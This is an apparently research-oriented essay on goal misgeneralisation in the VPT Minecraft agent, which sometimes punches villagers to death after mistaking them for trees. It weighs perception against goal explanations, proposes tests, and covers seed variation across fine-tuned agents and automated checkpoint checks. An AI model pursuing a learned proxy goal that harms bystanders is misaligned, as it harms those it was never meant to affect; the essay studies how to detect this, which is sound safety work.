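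Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish a shortcut policy from a shortcut reward function. A shortcut policy links a cue directly to an action. For example, the agent might press the attack button whenever it sees a brown shape under leaves. A shortcut reward function specifies an outcome, which the agent will reach by different means when circumstances change. The term goal misgeneralisation mainly refers to shortcut reward functions. Researchers could test whether VPT has one by putting a low wall or a ditch between it and the villager. An agent pursuing an outcome would find a way around, while one acting on reflex might punch the wall.

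Whether the goal is unintended depends on what the intended goal was. OpenAI rewarded VPT for logs, tools and diamonds, and the reward scheme did not cover villagers. If the intended goal was to collect wood, hitting a villager is a failure because it produces none. If the intended goal included not harming villagers, the reward scheme omitted part of that goal and is at least partly at fault.

Langosco and colleagues require the agent's reward to be low in the new environment. Ten seconds spent on a villager is 200 frames, and the training scheme multiplied the value of later rewards by 0.999 for each frame of delay:

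$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

By this measure, the attack reduces the value of VPT's future rewards by about 18%. But if we just count the items collected, the attack takes up only ten seconds, less than 2% of a ten-minute episode. VPT could kill a villager, move on to a real tree and still make its diamond pickaxe. The paper does not compare rewards with and without the villager-tree, so the case meets this requirement only if "low" means "lower than it could have been".

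### Is only the perception wrong?

A critic could accept all the evidence and still reject the label, because VPT may be trying to get wood, as intended, and mistaking the villager for a tree trunk. The error would then be in its perception rather than its goal.

Langosco and colleagues' own slides give this objection some support. Their example of a capability failure is a CoinRun agent that receives images with altered contrast, so the fault is in what the agent sees. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of image understanding in agent tasks, also separates "categorization confusion", where a model sees an object correctly but mislabels it, from "task misinterpretation", where the model misunderstands the goal. On the critic's account, the villager case is categorization confusion.

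Goals and perception are hard to separate in a trained agent. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a yellow line as its goal, then found that it preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They count this as goal misgeneralisation. We could describe the agent as wanting yellow things, or as wanting the yellow line and mistaking the gem for it, and both descriptions predict the same choice. Similarly, we could describe the agent that attacked the villager as wanting to attack brown things under leaves, or as wanting to attack a tree trunk and mistaking the villager for one.

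Langosco and colleagues suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. Recognising wood is part of both, because an agent needs it to predict that hitting wood will produce a log, and the reward for logs depends on the same category.

Some agents have a separate perception component, which makes it possible to tell where an error began. The agent in *StopWatch* (2026) searches for a named object, and its perception model outputs whether the object is in view and how far away it is. The researchers could therefore check what the model had output when each failed run was decided. Wrong outputs about whether the object was visible caused 43% of the failures, and wrong distances caused 26%. VPT has no such output to check, because a single network turns images into actions and no part of it is labelled as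 detecting trees.

Observing more behaviour may not settle the matter either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined attempts to split a policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure that turns the reward function into actions. They proved that the split is never unique. Applied to VPT, two of the possible splits are

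$$\pi = p_1(R_{\text{wood}}) = p_2(R_{\text{trunk-like}})$$

Here $R_{\text{wood}}$ rewards collecting wood, and $p_1$ is a planner that mistakes motionless villagers under leaves for tree trunks. $R_{\text{trunk-like}}$ rewards hitting anything that looks like a trunk, and $p_2$ is a planner that doesn't make this mistake. Testing the agent in more environments cannot show which pair is correct, because there is always a planner that fits the agent's behavior to either reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that choosing the simplest pair does not solve the problem. Researchers have to add assumptions, such as that VPT's visual recognition does not change when it has logs in its inventory.

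Philosophers have long debated a similar question about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small pellets thrown past it. Its inner state might represent a fly, in which case it is wrong about the pellet, or a small, dark, moving thing, in which case it is right. Bergman (2024) argues that a theory of representation may sometimes leave the answer open, and works out how much openness is acceptable. There may likewise be no fact about whether VPT's network represents trunks or brown shapes under leaves, because in training the two were almost always the same things.

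In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares (2023) disputes the term "misgeneralization". He distinguishes an AI that pursues a distorted version of the intended concept from one that never pursued that concept and only behaved as if it did. In VPT's case, the first would have a category of wood that includes some villagers, and the second would have a set of habits that happened to produce wood in training. Soares argues that the two need different remedies, and that the term suits the second especially badly because there was no concept to generalise.

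A reply to the post defends the term, arguing that it refers only to an agent's behavioural goal. The reply compares the CoinRun agent to an image classifier that has learned to recognise huskies by the snow around them. By that definition, the villager case counts if "attack trunk-like things" predicts VPT's actions better than "collect wood", regardless of what the network represents.

### Tests of the goal

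The most obvious test is whether VPT stops attacking when no log appears. If it is trying to collect wood and has mistaken the villager for a tree trunk, it should stop soon after the three seconds it takes to break a log, but if it attacks anything that looks like a trunk, it should continue. The results so far are mixed. VPT moved on after three to five seconds in the recorded episode but kept attacking for much longer in the fatal ones.

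VPT's short memory complicates this test. After 6.4 seconds of punching, every frame in its memory shows punching, so it may be unable to tell that the log should have broken by now. The right comparison is a trunk that never breaks, which researchers could create by making an unbreakable block look like a log. If VPT hits this block for as long as it hits the villager, its persistence comes from failing to track time and is little evidence of its goal.

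A better test would take away VPT's reason to want wood. Researchers could repeat the trial with four logs, in which VPT usually crafted, next to a villager-tree:

| Starting inventory | If VPT attacks to get wood | If VPT attacks trunk-like things |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Attacks the villager | Attacks the villager |
| Four logs | Crafts | Attacks the villager |

A control test would replace the villager with an ordinary tree. If VPT crafted beside the tree but attacked the villager, neither explanation would be right, and the hunting explanation would again seem more plausible.

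Researchers could also give VPT better evidence that the object is a villager by having it walk in the open for a few seconds, then stop under the leaves while those frames are still in memory. If VPT attacked less often than when the villager had been still from the start, the attacks would depend partly on mistaking the villager for a trunk. If it attacked just as often, it might not be using the earlier frames, or its attacks might not depend on what the object is.

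Researchers could also train a small classifier to tell villagers from trunks using the activity of VPT's later layers. If the classifier failed on villagers under leaves, that would favour the perception account. If it succeeded, the network would contain the information needed to avoid attacking the villager. This would fit Soares's point that a system can have an accurate concept without pursuing it, but it would not prove that VPT uses that information to choose its actions.

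### Allowing attacks only above 99% certainty

Jucys and colleagues also tried a simple fix. VPT often assigns a probability above 99.99% to attacking when a tree is directly in front of it, so they blocked every attack with a probability below 99%.

In the preliminary trial, the rule kept VPT from attacking the villager-tree and from swinging at the air as it ran. VPT chopped a tree, made a wooden pickaxe, and broke and picked up its crafting table. But when it tried to dig down through the grass, the rule left it stuck and unable to finish its task.

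The trial also shows that VPT's output distinguished the villager from the tree, at least in this run. Because the rule prevented an attack on the villager, VPT's attack probability must have stayed below 99% there, whereas it exceeded 99% in front of the tree. VPT may favour attacking a real trunk far more strongly, since even 99% and 99.99% are far apart in log-odds (4.6 and 9.2).

Digging fails under the rule because it requires many attacks in a row, even when VPT is only fairly sure of each. Breaking a grass block by hand takes 0.9 seconds, or 18 frames. Suppose VPT gives attacking a probability of 97% on each of them. Without the rule, it gets through the block without a pause more than half the time:

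$$0.97^{18} \approx 0.58$$

If the agent fails, it can try again. With the rule, it never strikes the block. Lowering the threshold to 95% would let this agent dig, but would protect the villager only if VPT's probability of attacking it stayed below 95%.

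## Generality: whether findings about one agent hold for others

Jucys and colleagues studied a single VPT checkpoint, meaning one saved copy of the network's weights, and compared themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat." They asked whether their analysis would apply to other checkpoints. Their only evidence that it would was a brief trial in which STEVE-1 demolished a village house. They expected that VPT agents retrained from different random starting weights might respond differently to the villager-tree.

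### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why retraining could change an agent in this way. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on data like the training data. Similarly, (5, 5) and (9, 1) both solve the equation $x + y = 10$ but give different values of $x - y$, which the equation doesn't determine. Random choices during training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, determine which of the equally good models the procedure returns.

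D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, where a network does better on its training data by learning the wrong rule. For example, surgeons often mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, so a network that diagnoses cancer from photographs makes better predictions if it relies on the ink. Every well-trained network should then have the same defect. Defects caused by underspecification vary between training runs, so researchers can tell the two problems apart by retraining.

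In an early example, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar kinds of sentences. But their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

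In game-playing agents, the same kind of randomness can change which object an agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and found that it preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated this experiment in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They simplified the maze so that training took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

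In one experiment, 100 agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem, although most navigated the maze just as well.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this split to how screens represent colour. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line by looking for either. A green line contains no red, so an agent that looks for red goes to the gem. Agents that look for green can detect both objects and seem to choose the line. An apparent preference for shape over colour may therefore depend on which colour channel the agent happened to learn from. To check this, the researchers took agents trained on plain black backgrounds and compared each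 one's choice between a green and a red line with its choice between the gem and the red line. One preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other, so the colour channel explains much of the split but not all of it.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A researcher who trained a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed this exception.

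### 140 fine-tuned versions of VPT

*MultiSTEVE-1s* (2026) applies this approach to VPT. The project used the STEVE-1 procedure to fine-tune VPT 140 times and released the resulting agents, more than 1,000 checkpoints saved during training, and software for analysing them. The runs differed only in their randomness. The original STEVE-1 cost about $60 to train, so 140 agents would cost about $8,400 at that rate, which is very little compared with training VPT.

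In some runs, the starting weights and the data both varied at random. In others, the only difference was that the project had flipped the least significant bit of one starting weight, which changes the weight by the smallest possible amount. The agents from these runs still behaved almost as differently from each other as the fully randomised ones did.

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) provides a precedent from image recognition. It compares two training runs of a small network, with one weight changed by a single bit, about $5 \times 10^{-10}$, in one of them. After three passes through the data, one copy classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%. By the end of training, both were at about 90%. Across many runs, the one-bit change produced nearly as much variation as all other sources of randomness together.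 Each update to the weights depends on the current weights, so a tiny difference grows until the two runs are effectively unrelated.

Fixing the random seed is not enough to recreate an agent, because graphics processors can round the same calculation slightly differently each time. Summers and Dinneen found that this rounding alone caused about as much variation as changing the starting weights. Researchers who want to study a particular agent therefore need its saved weights rather than a recipe for training it.

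The agents in *MultiSTEVE-1s* were similarly capable on familiar tasks but differed in how often they killed villagers. In one setting, one agent did so less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. The original VPT's rate of roughly 30% therefore doesn't reliably predict the rates of other agents, even closely related ones. The variation is also evidence against a purely structural explanation, because if the training data had made the attack inevitable, agents trained on the same kind of data should all attack at about the same rate.

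Picking the lowest and highest of many measurements exaggerates how much the agents differ. Suppose all 140 agents had the same 25% chance of killing the villager in each episode, and researchers ran 12 episodes with each agent. By chance alone, about four agents would never kill the villager and about eight would kill it in at least half their episodes. With 100 episodes each, chance would typically produce a range of only about 14% to 36%, so figures of 5% and 50% would be strong evidence of a real difference. Running a fresh set of episodes with the two extreme agents would also show whether they really differ.

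Even a real difference in killing may reflect something other than how often the agents mistake villagers for trees. A kill takes about 20 punches, so it depends heavily on persistence. Suppose that two agents attack every villager they meet, but one continues after each punch with probability 0.966 and the other with probability 0.861. Their killing rates would be

$$0.966^{20} \approx 0.50, \qquad 0.861^{20} \approx 0.05$$

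The agents may misidentify villagers equally often, with one stopping its attack sooner. Recording how often each agent approaches the villager and lands a first punch would test this.

The project also found that several attention heads researchers had described in VPT kept their roles after fine-tuning. However, the strength of attention to the same meaningful frame varied substantially between agents and between checkpoints of the same agent.

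That variation makes the key-frame idea easier to test. If attention to a particular frame helps an agent keep its place in the task, agents that attend to it more strongly should complete the next step more often. With 140 agents, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.24. They could then disable the relevant heads in agents with strong and weak attention to test whether the relationship is causal. If there were no correlation and disabling the heads made no difference, researchers could infer little about how an agent plays from a dark diagonal in its attention plot.

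The saved checkpoints could show when villager killing develops. If an agent's killing rate rises steadily during fine-tuning, something in the fine-tuning is probably encouraging it. If the rate jumps up and down between neighbouring checkpoints, the final figure depends partly on when training happened to stop.

### One pretraining run behind all of them

All 140 agents started from VPT's pretrained weights, so the heads that kept their roles may have inherited them. Lifshitz and colleagues' results suggest that the agents inherited other abilities too. When Lifshitz and colleagues trained an agent on their data from random weights, it collected dirt fairly well but could not find and chop down trees. *MultiSTEVE-1s* therefore shows that head roles can survive fine-tuning, but not whether a separately pretrained agent would develop the same ones.

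A separately pretrained agent would probably not have heads with the same roles in the same places. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, because swapping all the weights of heads 0.3 and 0.9 would leave the network computing exactly the same function. A researcher would have to search all 64 heads for one that behaves like VPT's head 0.9, which attends to the previous frame except when a menu opens or closes. Finding such a head in most of ten separately pretrained agents would be good evidence that its role is a common solution to the task.

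Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, make a related distinction between an artifact, which is one trained model such as the BERT that Google released, and the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, they pretrained BERT 25 times, with each run taking about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. *MultiSTEVE-1s* repeated only the fine-tuning, so it samples many outcomes of the STEVE-1 procedure but only one of the VPT procedure.

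Adding more fine-tuned agents does not make up for this. Suppose researchers estimate an average killing rate from $P$ pretraining runs, $F$ fine-tuned agents per run and $E$ episodes per agent. The variance of their estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{PF} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{PFE}$$

where $\sigma_P$, $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_E$ measure how much the result varies between pretraining runs, between fine-tuning runs and between episodes. With one pretraining run, the first term stays at $\sigma_P^2$ however many agents the researchers add. To take invented figures, let $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_F$ both be 10 percentage points and $\sigma_E$ be 43, with 100 episodes per agent. The standard error is then 10.0 points for 140 agents from one pretraining run, but 3.3 points for 140 agents spread over ten runs.

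Nobody knows how large $\sigma_P$ is for VPT, but in at least one small experiment, pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained a small transformer 278 times on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. In the training examples, the cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two.

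The models' pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. The researchers also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 different seeds each. Models that had clearly done well or badly continued to do so whatever the seed, and only borderline models varied much.

The difference lay in how the models represented the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to reproduce the internal activity of one of the best, the poor models' later accuracy on mixed examples rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to reproduce that model's outputs instead left their accuracy at about 7%. So two models can behave alike before fine-tuning and still learn different things from it.

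If Minecraft agents work the same way, another pretrained VPT could produce a family of agents that rarely attack villagers, or one in which nearly all do. But randomness in fine-tuning was evidently enough to produce a wide range of killing rates in *MultiSTEVE-1s*, so VPT may resemble the borderline models. The cities experiment used small models and artificial text, so it shows that pretraining can have a large effect but gives little indication of how large that effect is likely to be in VPT.

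### How many episodes a comparison takes

To compare how often two agents kill villagers, a researcher has to decide how many episodes to run. The usual approach is to fix two risks. A significance level of 5% means that if the agents are really the same, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the agents really differ by a given amount, the test will detect it 80% of the time. For true killing rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of episodes needed per agent is approximately

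$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the two risks. At 15 minutes of processor time per episode, the costs are as follows:

| Killing rates | Episodes per agent | Processor time for both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 50% | 12 | 6 hours |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 145 hours |

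The difference in rates appears squared in the denominator, so detecting a small difference takes many episodes. The formula also slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small. With Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on the normal approximation, separating 5% from 50% takes about 17 episodes per agent.

Comparing every pair of the 140 agents would take 9,730 tests. At the 5% level, nearly 500 of these would find a difference even if all the agents were identical. Researchers would have to use a much stricter threshold or estimate the spread across all the agents at once.

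It can take less work to answer a question about a cause than one about individual agents. Suppose researchers want to know whether the villager's brown clothes affect how often agents kill the villager. They could run every agent with a villager in brown and again with one in purple, then calculate the difference in each agent's killing rate. Sellam and colleagues call this a paired design. Each agent is compared with itself, so an agent that is generally aggressive does not distort the result.

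The Multi-Bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a random sample of models and a random sample of test cases, with replacement, and recalculating the average difference each time. The spread of these averages shows how much the result depends on the particular models and test cases. Applying the method to the 140 agents would show whether brown clothes matter for agents fine-tuned from VPT in general. To extend the finding to agents pretrained separately, researchers would also have to resample pretraining runs, and *MultiSTEVE-1s* has only one.

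### Agents with closed weights

Many capable game-playing agents are not open to outside researchers, who therefore cannot use all the methods that Jucys and colleagues applied to VPT:

| Method | What a researcher needs | Possible without the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Scene edits, judged by what the agent does | Control of the game and a way to run the agent | Yes |
| Scene edits, judged by action probabilities | The same, plus the probabilities | Only if the developer provides them |
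| Replacing frames in a recording | A way to send the agent chosen images | Only if the interface accepts them |
| Attention plots | A record of the network's internal activity | No |
| Gradient saliency maps | The ability to calculate gradients through the network | No |
| Ablation and steering | The ability to change the internal activity | No |

Scene edits can be used on other agents because they require access only to an agent's inputs and outputs. D'Amour and colleagues describe a general version of this method, called contrastive evaluation, which changes one property of an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. For example, showing a villager-tree with the villager in purple instead of brown would be a contrastive evaluation for any Minecraft agent that plays from the screen.

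Without access to the action probabilities, such tests require many more episodes, because the researcher has to count attacks and the sample sizes above apply.

The scenes also transfer less well to other agents than the method does. The villager-tree scene relies on a mistake that an agent trained to chop trees might make. An agent trained mainly to build houses might treat villagers correctly but confuse something else, which this scene would not reveal. Researchers would have to look for likely confusions again for each new agent and game.

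Open weights for a single checkpoint aren't enough to establish generality either. To find out which properties depend on chance, researchers need several trained versions, or the data, code and computing power to make them. VPT is unusual because the STEVE-1 procedure can produce new versions with little compute. Only the developer of a closed agent can run the comparison, but it could let outsiders submit scenes and then publish the results for several training runs.

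### Checking every new checkpoint

Jucys and colleagues point out that if an agent's internal mechanisms change unpredictably during training, analysing each updated version by hand will be too slow. They call for methods that developers can apply automatically after each significant change to a deployed model. Developers also cannot avoid this work by finding a reliable random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), a study of language models, found that none of five seeds, including the commonly used 42, was consistently best across tasks.

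An automatic check of a Minecraft agent could start by feeding each new checkpoint a fixed set of recordings and reporting where the log-odds of attacking have changed. This takes little compute because the game doesn't have to run. It could miss some changes, though, because the recordings follow an earlier agent's path, and the new agent might have walked somewhere else.

The check would therefore also need live episodes in test scenes, scored by a program that reads from the game whether a villager died or the agent collected a log. How many episodes it needs depends on the standard. To conclude with 95% confidence that an agent kills villagers less than 5% of the time, a developer would need 59 episodes without a kill:

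$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.049$$

That takes about 15 hours of processor time. Unsafe agents would usually fail much sooner, because the test can stop at the first kill. An agent that kills in 30% of episodes would last only three or four episodes on average. But even a fairly safe agent that kills in 2% of episodes would fail about 70% of the time. If a developer tested 1,000 checkpoints that each killed in exactly 5% of episodes, about 49 would pass by luck.

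The internal checks would require turning descriptions of heads into measurements. "Attends to the previous frame" could become the average attention weight on that frame while no menu is open. The program could calculate this for all 64 heads, in case a different head now has that role, then disable the highest-scoring head and measure the change in log-odds. An alarm for a falling score would need a threshold based on how much the score normally varies. For agents fine-tuned from VPT, the *MultiSTEVE-1s* checkpoints could be used to estimate that variation. Attention to the same frame varied widely among similarly capable agents, so a threshold based on a single agent would probably cause many false alarms.
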